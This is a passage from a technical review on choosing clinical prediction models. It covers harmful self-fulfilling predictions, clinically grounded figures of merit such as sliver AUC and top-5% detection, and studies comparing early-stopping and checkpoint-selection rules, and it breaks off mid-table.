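Treatment decisions based on a model can make its predictions come true, so a model may harm patients and still validate well afterwards. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate, and then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumors, whose predicted survival is better. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

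A hypothetical example illustrates the effect on the metrics. Half of the patients have fast-growing tumors, and only they benefit from radiotherapy.

| Tumor | Predicted survival | Actual survival when all get radiotherapy | Actual survival when the model guides treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. Yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because survival now differs more between the two groups, and the log loss improves from 0.673 to 0.632. Calibration gets worse, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But if the developer retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 20% for that group and be perfectly calibrated, and the hospital will continue to withhold the treatment.

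Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting where the model uses one binary feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
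| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row applies to many preventive treatments. If doctors start giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one. Their outcomes become more like those of the low-risk patients, and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

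In the same setting, the researchers prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes. Doctors either treat the same patients as before or have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. The researchers' simulations show that harm can occur alongside a rise in AUC of more than 0.1, even when treatment effects are not extreme and treatment helps on average.

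These results do not show how often hospitals deploy harmful models. Past treatment usually varied from patient to patient, and real models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging a model that a hospital has already deployed without proper evaluation.

The data a developer uses for model selection can already contain the same problem. When doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death appears to confirm the prediction, even if the patient would have recovered. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines how this affects medical knowledge. A developer who validates on records of these cases will favor models that reproduce the doctors' pessimism.

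New treatments can make old predictions wrong without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the technology improves, the hospital's records will not show that these patients could now survive, because none of them receive ECMO.

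The argument applies to models that predict an outcome treatment can change, but not to a model that detects coagulated blood or a twin pregnancy, because acting on the result does not change whether it was correct.

### Evidence that patients do better

To find out whether a model helps patients, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes when the model is used with what would have happened without it. Validation data cannot supply that comparison, and net benefit does not either, because researchers calculate it using an assumed value for treating an ill patient.

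Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model is not enough to show that the model helped, because the mix of recorded cases may also change. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study in which the odds of dying of sepsis in the hospital fell by 44% after the introduction of an alert based on the Epic model. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases with 20 deaths. After introducing an alert, it records 100 similar cases, again with 20 deaths, plus 50 mild cases with 2 deaths. Recorded mortality falls from 20% to about 15%, even though the alert has prevented no deaths.

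Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomized trial the best test. In such a trial, researchers randomly choose which caregivers get access to the model, then compare average patient outcomes between caregivers with and without access. Because assignment is random, general trends in care affect both groups and cannot explain a difference between them.

When the aim is to decide who should get a treatment, a developer can also predict each patient's outcome with and without it. This requires either large trials with detailed patient data or observational data that record everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. In the radiotherapy example, such a model could show that patients with fast-growing tumors benefit more. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly argue that finding the patients who would benefit most from care programs is a causal problem, which health systems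 turn into a prediction problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

Trials are too slow and expensive to compare forty checkpoints, so developers still need a metric to choose which model to test. Simulating the care pathway can improve that choice. The simulation follows each patient from the model's score to the alert, the staff's response, the treatment and its effect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. One model flags 30 of them, but doctors are already treating 20 of those. Another flags only 25, of whom doctors are already treating 10. If staff respond to half of the remaining alerts, the first model leads to earlier treatment for 5 patients and the second for 7 or 8. The second model is more useful despite its lower sensitivity, provided its false alarms do not overwhelm the staff.

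Wong and colleagues simulated only one step of such a pathway, the silencing of repeat alerts, and most of the remaining alerts were false. A full simulation would also need to estimate how much patients benefit from earlier treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite a 4% increase in mortality for each hour of delay in treating sepsis, but this is an association, and patients treated late may differ in other ways from those treated early. A developer can rerun the simulation with smaller treatment effects and lower response rates to see whether the same model still performs best.

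## Turning a clinical requirement into a figure of merit

To select models by clinical performance, a developer needs a number that measures it. Delahunt and colleagues describe two steps. First, the developer works out how the model's outputs determine what happens to a patient, and combines this with the clinic's requirements to get a figure of merit. Second, the developer uses that figure in place of validation loss. The first step takes more thought because much of the information it needs is not in the data set.

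### From the clinic's decision to a number

The developer needs to know who acts on the output, whether they act on a patient, a slide or an hour of monitoring, how many cases they can handle, and the minimum performance they would accept. In the twin-pregnancy project, the users work in places without trained sonographers. They move the ultrasound probe along set paths without interpreting the image, and the model gives each exam one score. The minimum specificity is 90%, so a natural figure of merit is the sensitivity at that specificity. Delahunt and colleagues based their targets on talks with clinicians, strategy documents from groups such as the Gates Foundation, and how far the project was from regulatory approval.

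The path from output to patient includes the cutoff and every rule that the clinic will apply, such as the two-frame rule or the muting of repeat alarms described earlier. The developer should set a new cutoff for each candidate only if the clinic can do the same, for the reason illustrated by the model with halved risks in the first section.

Capacity can replace the score cutoff. A clinic that can examine only 50 people will take the 50 with the highest scores, whatever those scores are.

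### Five criteria applied to two models

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition. The table shows how many patients each model flags at three cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Model J: affected | Model J: unaffected | Model K: affected | Model K: unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| Middle | 60 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Loose | 90 | 450 | 90 | 360 |

*Sensitivity at 90% specificity* is measured here at the middle cutoff, where both models reach the limit of 90 false positives. J detects 60% of affected patients at that cutoff, and K detects 70%. In cross-validation, a single cutoff can give a different specificity in each fold because each fold's model has its own scale of scores. Delahunt and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that those of unaffected patients have the same median and spread in every fold.

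*Sliver AUC* is the average sensitivity over all the false positive rates that the clinic allows:

Sliver AUC = (1/f) ∫₀ᶠ TPR(x) dx

Here f is one minus the minimum specificity, and TPR(x) is the sensitivity at a false positive rate of x. With a 90% minimum, f is 0.10. Model J's ROC curve starts at zero, reaches a sensitivity of 0.50 at a false positive rate of 0.02, and reaches 0.60 at 0.10. The area consists of two trapezoids:

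0.02 × (0 + 0.50)/2 + 0.08 × (0.50 + 0.60)/2 = 0.049

Dividing by 0.10 gives a sliver AUC of 0.49. The same steps give 0.43 for model K. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ranks patients at random scores 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the full AUC.

*Average net benefit* is net benefit averaged over the range of threshold probabilities that clinicians consider plausible, here 5% to 20%. The calculation assumes that both models are calibrated.

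*Recall under a minimum precision* is the highest sensitivity at any cutoff where at least a required share of the flagged patients have the condition. If the minimum is 50%, both models need the strict cutoff, because precision at the middle cutoff is 40% for J and 44% for K.

*The detection rate among the top k patients* suits the clinic with limited capacity. If k is 50, the clinic would find about 37 affected patients by examining 50 of the 68 patients in model J's highest group, and about 31 by examining model K's top 50. Precision and net benefit would rank the models in the same order, as Flores and colleagues show, because with k fixed all three measures depend on the number of affected patients among those k.

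| Figure of merit | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 60% | 70% |
| 90% sliver AUC | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Average net benefit, thresholds 5% to 20% | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| Recall with precision of at least 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Detection rate in the top 5% | 37% | 31% |

Model J is better at the very top of the ranking, and model K is better a little further down. K is the better choice for a clinic that will operate at exactly 90% specificity, because it finds ten more affected patients for the same number of false alarms. J has the higher sliver AUC because that metric also counts stricter cutoffs that this clinic will not use. Sliver AUC is more suitable when 90% is only a minimum and the final specificity may be higher.

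Delahunt and colleagues plot an example in which sliver AUC reverses the ranking by full AUC. The first model has a full AUC of 0.90 and a 90% sliver AUC of 0.82, while the second has a full AUC of 0.96 and a 90% sliver AUC of 0.77. Since the sliver makes up a tenth of the full area, average sensitivity over the other nine tenths must be about 0.91 for the first model and 0.98 for the second. The second model's higher full AUC therefore comes entirely from specificities below 90%, which the clinic has ruled out.

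The published code for sliver AUC needs care when many patients have the same score. If no point on the ROC curve falls exactly on the limit, the code extends the last sensitivity inside the limit as a flat line. Model B from the earlier section sorts patients into only two groups, so the only point inside the limit has a sensitivity of zero and the code returns a sliver AUC of 0. Drawing a straight line to the next point instead gives 0.14. Model A scores higher by either method, although the clinic that acts at a 10% risk needs model B and would accept its specificity of 66%. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed floors for this reason, and a more precise calculation does not resolve their objection.

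### Malaria: the lowest detectable parasite density

For malaria, Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning use the limit of detection introduced earlier, L = 3.3σ/S. S is the average share of parasites the model finds, and σ is the variation in false positives between patients. The formula already includes a patient specificity of 95%, so the developer only has to minimize L.

The software has two cutoffs: the score above which it counts an object as a parasite, and the count above which it calls the patient infected. The researchers choose them together:

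1. For each possible score cutoff, count the false positives in every validation patient without malaria.
2. Set the count cutoff so that the required share of these patients test negative.
3. Estimate S from infected patients, and calculate L.
4. Keep the pair of cutoffs with the lowest L.

S can be estimated well enough from infected patients with high parasite counts, which helps because samples near the limit are hard to obtain. A few patients often have far more false positives than the rest. In that case the researchers replace the mean with the median and measure the spread separately on each side of it, or set the count cutoff directly from a percentile. They also warn that clinics may need different count cutoffs because their blood samples differ.

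The same software can need another figure of merit for another user. Researchers who monitor drug resistance already know that the patient is infected and want an accurate parasite count. For them, Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning use

Counting error = σ_S/S + σ/(S × P)

where σ_S is the variation in S between patients and P is the true number of parasites per microliter. The next table applies both figures to one invented model at three score cutoffs.

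| Score cutoff | S | σ_S | σ | Limit of detection | Counting error at 10,000 parasites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 4 points | 50 | 174 | 5% |
| Middle | 85% | 8 points | 22 | 85 | 10% |
| Strict | 50% | 10 points | 15 | 99 | 20% |

The middle cutoff is best for diagnosis, where a few false positives can hide a light infection. The loose cutoff is best for monitoring, because false positives hardly matter among 10,000 parasites.

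### Infection and sepsis: a filter before the ranking

A developer can also use a requirement to remove candidates before ranking the rest. *Development of Machine Learning Classifiers for Blood-based Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Buturović, Mayhew and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach for TriVerity, a blood test for emergency departments. The test measures the activity of 29 genes and reports separate scores for bacterial infection, viral infection and severe illness. Each score falls into one of five bands, from very low to very high.

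The company was still building its instrument during most of the development, so it trained the models mainly on data from other machines. The models had to give similar results on the new instrument, and on repeated samples from the same patient. The developers measured some blood samples more than once, on different machines, and compared the predicted probabilities. During the hyperparameter search, they discarded every candidate whose predictions varied too much between measurements of the same sample, however accurate it was. They ranked the rest by a three-class version of AUC, with classes for bacterial, viral and no infection.

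The filter, set to a minimum correlation of 0.92, raised the agreement between machines for a neural network's bacterial predictions from 0.89 to 0.94. The network's validation AUC barely changed, from 0.834 to 0.832. The filter made almost no difference for logistic regression, which the company finally chose. Measuring agreement still showed differences that AUC did not, since two other algorithms had the same validation AUC of 0.83 but correlations between machines of 0.95 and 0.88.

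Delahunt and colleagues cite the work of Buturović and colleagues as the only earlier example they know of, and say it built a regulatory constraint into the optimization metric. Buturović and colleagues, however, describe the agreement between repeated samples as a safety property, and they maximized an ordinary AUC. They would have preferred to rank candidates by measures such as sensitivity and specificity, but thought the choice of cutoffs could not be fully automated. This objection is stronger for TriVerity, which needs twelve cutoffs, than for a test with one cutoff and a required specificity.

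The developers used clinical targets to set the cutoffs. Their main measure was each band's likelihood ratio, or how many times more common the band is among patients with the condition than among those without it. In the validation data, the highest bacterial band had a ratio of 7.6, which would raise a 50% probability of bacterial infection to 88%. Because a developer could inflate this ratio by reserving the band for a few extreme cases, the search for cutoffs also included a target for coverage, the share of patients in the lowest and highest bands, and penalized any shortfall. Likelihood ratios also matter to the regulator. Innolitics, a consultancy that summarizes filings to the US Food and Drug Administration, lists ratios that rise from band to band among the criteria for TriVerity.

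### Chagas disease: the 5% whom Brazil can test

The PhysioNet Challenge is an annual competition for algorithms that interpret medical signals. In 2025, teams had to identify people with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). A blood test can confirm the infection, but testing capacity is limited. *Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Saghafi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers estimated that many places in Brazil could test about 5% of patients. They scored each model by the share of all infected patients who were among the 5% it rated most likely to have the disease.

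In terms of the ROC curve, a clinic with capacity for a share m of its patients has to satisfy

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR ≤ m

where π is the prevalence and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With a prevalence of 2% and a capacity of 5%, the false positive rate is about 5% for a model that finds nobody and 3% for a perfect one. The score is therefore close to sensitivity at a specificity of 95% to 97%. When several patients tie for the last places, the organizers use the number of infected patients expected if the order among them is random. This stops a team from gaining by the order in which its software happens to list them.

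The score also depends on prevalence in the validation data. In one of the Brazilian collections, REDS-II, more than half of the ECGs came from infected patients, so even a perfect model could have placed only 9% of those ECGs in the top 5%. The organizers therefore added slightly altered copies of ECGs from uninfected patients until the prevalence was about 2%.

The winning model scored 0.468 on the REDS-II test data. In a population of 1,000 with 20 infected people, that means finding 9 of them with 50 blood tests, while random selection would find 1. The same model scored 0.125 on another collection, ELSA-Brasil, which means finding 2 or 3. Most patients in ELSA-Brasil had no symptoms, and Reyna and colleagues consider it the closest match to a national screening program. The best score there, 0.164, came from the team that finished seventh overall. Teams received feedback during the competition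 only on REDS-II data, so even with a well-chosen figure of merit, they were improving their models for a different group of patients.

In the ELSA-Brasil results, AUC and the competition score also ranked two Chagas models differently. The older model had a higher AUC than one built on ECGFounder, a network pretrained on a large ECG collection (0.595 against 0.587), but a lower detection rate in the top 5% (0.118 against 0.129). The difference in detection is about three of the 280 infected patients.

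Reyna and colleagues note that prevalence and testing capacity vary between regions and change over time. A developer can prepare for this by calculating the detection rate at several capacities, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, and checking whether the same model has the highest rate at each.

### Faults in a figure of merit and how to fix them

A model can reach perfect sensitivity by flagging everyone, like the seizure detector described earlier that predicts one continuous seizure, and perfect precision by flagging a single patient correctly. The developer can prevent this by limiting false positives when maximizing sensitivity, limiting missed cases when maximizing precision, or fixing the number of patients flagged. For malaria, Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning add that sensitivity means little without the patients' parasite densities. The World Health Organization tests microscopists on infected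 slides with 80 to 200 parasites per microliter, so a model that finds every patient with more than 1,000 may still fall short of that standard.

Object-level precision depends on parasite density, just as patient-level precision depends on prevalence. A model that finds every parasite but produces 100 false positives per microliter of blood has a precision of 99% in a patient with 10,000 parasites per microliter, but 50% in a patient with 100. The developer should calculate precision at the lowest density that the clinic needs to detect, or report false positives per microliter instead.

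Any criterion with a cutoff also hides near misses. Suppose two checkpoints each find 60 of 100 affected patients at 90% specificity. The first ranks another 20 just below the cutoff, while the second ranks the remaining 40 at the bottom. Both have the same sensitivity at 90% specificity, and 90% sliver AUC doesn't count the near misses either, because they lie outside the sliver. The first checkpoint would be much better if the clinic could accept slightly more false positives.

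Delahunt and colleagues plot sensitivity and specificity against the cutoff, and prefer checkpoints whose curves are shallow near the required specificity. They also inspect histograms of the scores and calculate the Fisher distance, which is the gap between the average scores of patients with and without the condition, divided by the sum of the two groups' standard deviations. But the slopes of the curves depend on the scale of the scores. An overconfident network that pushes most scores towards 0 or 1 can have shallow curves in between without ranking patients any better. Comparing sensitivity at 88%, 90% and 92% specificity is a check that does not depend on scale.

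Another fault is choosing a weight that does not come from anyone's stated preference. Weinreich, McDonough and colleagues (2025), in *Optimised machine learning for time-to-event prediction in healthcare*, built a model to predict when people with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, will need a feeding tube. They tuned it with a score that weighted the error in the predicted time three times as heavily as AUC, then chose the final model by weighting three measures equally. They had good reason to include the timing error, since tuning by a ranking measure alone made it worse. They explain that the 3-to-1 ratio prioritized timing while keeping some information about classification, but not why the ratio should be three. Their timing error also counts early and late predictions equally, although placing the tube late carries a higher risk of death around the procedure.

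Accuracy also implies a relative weight for false positives and false negatives, because it corresponds to a threshold of 50%. In Flores and colleagues' model of prostate cancer screening, that threshold means counting erectile dysfunction caused by unnecessary treatment as half as bad as death.

The best remedy is to ask clinicians or patients for their threshold probability, as in the biopsy example earlier. If they cannot give one, the developer can calculate the weight at which the choice of model changes. Above a threshold of about 12%, a clinic using model J would flag only its highest-risk group, while one using model K would still flag its top two. Model K would then find 20 more affected patients and produce 72 more false positives, so it is better if one missed case is worse than 3.6 false positives. Clinicians may be able to judge whether that is true even if they cannot agree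 on an exact weight.

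## Experiments on choosing the stopping point

The easiest way to use a figure of merit is to choose a checkpoint from a single training run. Several recent studies show that validation loss and the measure that matters for the task can be best at very different epochs. Fewer of these studies test which checkpoint does better on patients whose data were not used to make the choice.

### Twin pregnancies on ultrasound

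For the twin-pregnancy project, Delahunt and colleagues trained five neural networks, one for each cross-validation fold, on unguided ultrasound videos called blind sweeps from Zambia and the United States. They trained each network for 40 epochs, numbered 0 to 39, using balanced cross-entropy, which usually means the rarer class gets extra weight. After every epoch, they calculated five criteria on the validation exams. The table gives the results for the one fold they show.

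| Criterion | Best epoch | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 22 | Got worse, with some noise |
| AUC | About 20 | Stayed flat |
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 29 | Mostly stayed at its maximum |
| Fisher distance | 35 | Training ended four epochs later |
| 90% sliver AUC | 39 | Training ended |

Validation loss was lowest at epoch 22, but sensitivity at the project's minimum specificity improved until epoch 29. Sliver AUC, which averages sensitivity over the specificities that the clinic allows, was still rising when training stopped at epoch 39, so its best epoch may be later.

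The full AUC can stay flat while the sliver AUC rises, because the sliver counts for only a tenth of it. A fall of 0.01 in average sensitivity over the rest of the curve would cancel a rise of 0.09 in sliver AUC, and a smaller rise might not show in the full AUC at all.

### What the later epochs gave up

Plots of the exam scores suggest that the network got worse at part of its task. Twins are hard to recognize before about 80 days of pregnancy, and every checkpoint gave exams of these early twins low scores. Their scores were somewhat higher at epoch 22 than at epoch 35, but at epoch 22 the scores for single pregnancies were also high and spread out. By epoch 35, the early twins had very low scores, while scores for single pregnancies had moved closer to 0 and those for later twins closer to 1. Delahunt and colleagues describe the early twins as "sacrificed" for better separation overall.

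This trade could also explain part of the rise in validation loss. Suppose a later checkpoint lowers the scores of all single pregnancies from 20% to 5% and those of all early twins from 20% to 2%. The log loss falls by 0.17 for each single pregnancy and rises by 2.30 for each early twin. If the two classes carry equal weight, the validation loss rises when early cases make up more than about 7.5% of the twins, other things being equal. But if a clinic would have missed those twins at either checkpoint, their lower scores do not make its detection any worse. Overconfidence could also have raised the loss. Delahunt and colleagues did not recalibrate the checkpoints before comparing their losses, so the two causes cannot be separated.

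Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on when women come for the exam. A clinic that mostly sees them after the third month loses very little, but one that sees many of them earlier might prefer epoch 22 or ask them to come back. Sensitivity calculated on all exams together hides this trade-off because it depends on the mix of gestational ages in the validation set, but a developer can calculate it separately for exams before and after 80 days.

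Delahunt and colleagues also compared histograms of the scores at seven epochs. The scores for twin and single pregnancies overlapped more at epoch 22 than at epochs 29 to 39, and epoch 35 had the smallest changes in sensitivity and specificity around the required operating point. This is weak evidence in favor of the later epochs, because growing overconfidence can have similar effects on such plots.

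The experiment clearly shows that the criteria select different epochs. It is weaker evidence that a later checkpoint would detect more twins among new patients, because there was no separate test set. The epoch with the highest sensitivity was chosen on the same data used to score it, so its sensitivity there could not be lower than epoch 22's, even if it would be on new patients. Sensitivity rose steadily over many epochs and all five folds reportedly behaved similarly, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Still, neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same network scored on the same exams, so the smoothness of the curve adds little independent evidence.

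The paper does not give the number of twins, which matters here. Documentation from Global Health Labs (2025), which funded the work, says that twins were "nominally excluded" from the collection used for the twin model, although some were present. Each fold may therefore have contained few twins. As a simple check, the researchers could have chosen an epoch number from the curves of four folds and then measured the sensitivity at that epoch in the fifth.

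### Ranking all checkpoints or stopping early

Apicella and colleagues did use separate test sets, in a general study that was not limited to medicine. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets of at least 1,000 rows, and a much deeper network, ResNet-50, on two collections of small photographs. They judged the chosen checkpoints by three target metrics:

- accuracy
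- macro-F1, which is the F1 score calculated for each class and then averaged, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one
- the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a measure of the correlation between predicted and true classes, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1

The experiments also used cross-entropy, PolyLoss and C-Loss as training losses. PolyLoss adds a term to cross-entropy that grows as the predicted probability of the true class falls, and C-Loss caps the penalty for a confident error. The three losses and the target metric each served as a selection criterion.

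Their measure of success is the relative selection gap:

Gap = (best test score of any checkpoint − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / best test score of any checkpoint

If the best checkpoint in a run has a test macro-F1 of 0.80 and the developer's criterion picks one with 0.70, the gap is 0.125, which is the difference divided by the best score. Nobody could reliably choose the best checkpoint, because finding it requires the test data and some of its lead is luck, but the gap is useful for comparing criteria on the same run. Apicella and colleagues summarize the gap by its 95th percentile, the value that only one run in twenty exceeds, so their figures describe bad outcomes rather than typical ones.

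The researchers compared post-hoc selection, their term for ranking all the checkpoints after full training, with early stopping at a patience of 20 epochs. They completed every training run and then worked out where early stopping would have halted it, so both methods used the same checkpoints. The table gives the 95th-percentile gaps for networks trained with cross-entropy.

| Data and target metric | Post-hoc, by cross-entropy | Post-hoc, by target metric | Early stopping, by cross-entropy | Early stopping, by target metric |
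|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.171 | 0.198 |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 0.312 | 0.171 | 0.335 | 0.434 |
| Tabular, MCC | 0.165 | 0.107 | 0.185 | 0.324 |
| Images, accuracy | 0.183 | 0.018 | 0.183 | 0.030 |
| Images, macro-F1 | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Images, MCC | 0.083 | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.007 |

After full training, selecting by the target metric worked better than selecting by cross-entropy in every row. On tabular data, the gap was 0.171 with macro-F1 and 0.312 with cross-entropy. With early stopping, the order on tabular data reversed, and the gap was 0.434 with macro-F1 and 0.335 with cross-entropy. Early stopping barely changed the cross-entropy result, so macro-F1's larger gap came mostly from ending training too soon.

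On the images, the target metric was still far better than cross-entropy with early stopping. The gaps for cross-entropy are the same under both methods, which suggests that the validation loss reached its minimum early and never returned to it. C-Loss did about as well as the target metric on these networks, with a post-hoc gap of 0.016 for accuracy. This would fit the overconfidence described earlier, which C-Loss penalizes less than cross-entropy.

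The first version of the paper considered only accuracy as a target and advised developers not to select by it, especially with early stopping. It also included some datasets with only about 100 rows, where validation accuracy is very unstable. The revised version drops those datasets, adds two metrics and the image networks, and finds that no criterion is best in every case.

None of the three target metrics is a clinical requirement. All three score the class the network rates most probable, which for two classes means a fixed threshold of 50%. The study did not test AUC or sensitivity at a fixed specificity, so the exact gaps it measured probably would not hold in a clinic that sets its own cutoff. The problem with early stopping is more general, because it comes from how such metrics change during training.

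### Why a stepwise metric can end training too soon

A metric that counts classifications changes only when a case crosses the threshold. Suppose a validation set has 150 patients, 15 of them with the condition, and the network starts by giving everyone a risk of about 10%. It therefore classifies them all as unaffected, and macro-F1 is 0.47. Over the next 25 epochs it raises the risk of the affected patients to 40%. The validation loss falls at every epoch, but macro-F1 stays at 0.47 because no patient has crossed the 50% threshold. The stopping rule of Apicella and colleagues does not count a tie as an improvement, so a patience of 20 would end the training just before macro-F1 began to rise.

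Chance can have the same effect. If two borderline patients happen to fall on the right side of the threshold at epoch 8, the network must exceed that score within 20 epochs for training to continue, even if its underlying performance is improving.

The most extreme figures in the study come from image networks trained with C-Loss. With macro-F1 as the stopping criterion, the 95th-percentile gap was 0.972, meaning the retained checkpoint had less than 3% of the best macro-F1 in the run. That network had probably barely started to learn. Ranking all the checkpoints of the same runs by macro-F1 gave a gap of 0.037.

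The patience in these experiments was very short compared with the training. It was 20 epochs for the tabular networks, which could train for up to 20,000 epochs at a low, fixed learning rate. Apicella and colleagues did not vary the patience, but a longer one would presumably have reduced the gaps.

Some clinical metrics are coarser than others. With 30 twins and 300 single pregnancies in a validation set, sensitivity at 90% specificity can take only 31 values. Sliver AUC can take about 900, because it compares each twin with each of the 30 highest-scoring single pregnancies. Sliver AUC is therefore less likely to stay the same for many epochs, though it can still fluctuate by chance.

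Stopping by validation loss avoids the plateaus but can end training before the model reaches the checkpoint with the best clinical metric. In the twin experiment, a patience of five epochs on the validation loss would have ended training by epoch 27, before sensitivity reached its maximum. *Pyramid-level training with stain normalization for breast cancer lymph-node metastasis segmentation* describes a similar case. Validation loss was lowest at epoch 7 and then stayed almost flat, while the validation Dice score rose to its peak of 0.951 at epoch 28. The developers used a patience of seven epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best Dice score. Applying the same patience to the loss would have ended training by epoch 14.

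If computing time allows, the safest procedure is to fix the number of epochs in advance, save every checkpoint and rank them afterwards. Otherwise, developers could use one criterion, with high patience, to decide when to stop and another to choose the checkpoint. Apicella and colleagues propose studying such rules but have not tested any.

### Medical comparisons on separate test data

Training longer and then selecting a model on a task metric does not always help. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 547 slides of breast tissue, using features from a large pretrained pathology network that they left unchanged. The hardest slides show atypia, abnormal growth that lies between harmless changes and cancer. Before their main analysis, they compared four stopping rules, with 15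 trained models for each, and scored the models on held-out slides and on 118 slides from another hospital.

| Stopping rule | Median epoch kept | Test AUC for atypia | Test F1 for atypia | AUC at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 2 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Highest validation AUC for atypia | 9 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Fixed at 20 epochs | 19 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
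| Fixed at 40 epochs | 39 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Stopping by AUC for atypia gave a slightly lower AUC for atypia than stopping by validation loss, both in the test data and at the other hospital. Hernandez and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences, and some may be due to chance. But the later checkpoints showed no sign of being better, and the fixed runs overfitted, so the early minimum of the validation loss was a good stopping point in this case.

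A likely reason for the result is that few atypical slides were available to calculate the validation AUC. *Domain-Adaptive Transfer Learning for HPV Lesion Classification in Whole Slide Images* reports validation folds with only 22 to 32 positive examples, where the AUC swung widely from one epoch to the next. The paper urges caution in using validation AUC to stop training or pick a checkpoint.

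In two other studies, models stopped by validation loss did worse than models trained for longer. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) evaluates models that predict which of several possible events will happen to a patient first, and when. On a breast cancer dataset, the neural networks generally had better calibration, discrimination and clinical utility after a fixed 300 epochs than with early stopping on validation loss. The DeepHit network was a slight exception on one ranking measure.

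*DeepFRAG* (Koch and Giladi, 2026) compared two stopping rules for networks trained to detect cancer from the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood of 153 people. One rule stopped training once the training loss was low and stable. The other stopped after validation loss had risen for five epochs in a row, and restored the checkpoint from before the rise. The training-loss rule gave a higher median AUC in cross-validation and about half as much variation. However, the validation-loss rule required setting aside a tenth of the training data, so those networks also had fewer examples to learn from. Neither study selected checkpoints by a clinical metric. The two studies are evidence against stopping at the first rise in validation loss, but they do not show what a developer should use instead.

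Two comparisons found large gains from stopping by F1 score, but both gains may have come from a shift in the decision threshold. Hernandez and colleagues tested this directly, with a hypothesis they had written down beforehand. On the official training, validation and test split of their slides, stopping by validation F1 instead of loss raised test F1 by 0.15 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.23). The share of slides classified as atypical also rose by 10 percentage points, and the AUC did not clearly change. Under cross-validation, switching from loss to F1 as the stopping rule had no effect on F1. Lowering the threshold for atypia on the checkpoint chosen by loss would probably have produced much the same gain.

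Lin and Grewal (2026), in *Deep Learning for Freezing of Gait Detection*, trained networks to detect when people with Parkinson's disease suddenly become unable to step forward. The networks classified two-second recordings from a sensor worn on the lower back at home, and each network was tested on a person whose data had not been used to train it. They report an average F1 of 0.55 when they stopped training based on F1, compared with 0.37 when they used AUC. Training took about half as long with AUC because AUC leveled off early. They recommend using F1 to decide when to stop if the classes are unbalanced.

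But Lin and Grewal also gave the networks stopped by AUC a more aggressive loss function, heavier weights for freezing episodes and a sampling scheme that repeated those episodes. They calculate that these corrections together gave freezing about 60 times its normal weight, and blame them for a network that labeled nearly everything as freezing. The two sets of networks ranked the recordings about equally well, with an average AUC of 0.78 for those stopped by AUC and 0.77 for those stopped by F1. The networks with the low F1 mainly needed a higher cutoff. To find out whether a stopping rule has produced a better network, a developer should use the clinic's own rule to set each checkpoint's cutoff on validation data before comparing the checkpoints on the test set.

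## Experiments on choosing hyperparameters

Models from a hyperparameter search can differ much more than checkpoints from one training run, which are successive states of the same network. The choice of selection criterion could therefore matter more in a hyperparameter search. Vereijken and colleagues note that most research on these searches has compared search methods, and that far less has examined the criterion used to select the final model.

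### Fifteen criteria on Dutch primary-care records

Their own study compares fifteen criteria on records from around 350 general practices in the Netherlands. The researchers built models for three tasks, using about 1,200 inputs that recorded each patient's age group, sex, and diagnoses and prescriptions from the previous year. For criteria that need a decision threshold, such as recall, they set it at the prevalence of the outcome. The last column of the table shows how many false positives count as much as one missed case at that threshold, according to the odds rule for threshold probabilities.

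| Outcome | Patients | With the outcome | Threshold | False positives equal to one missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
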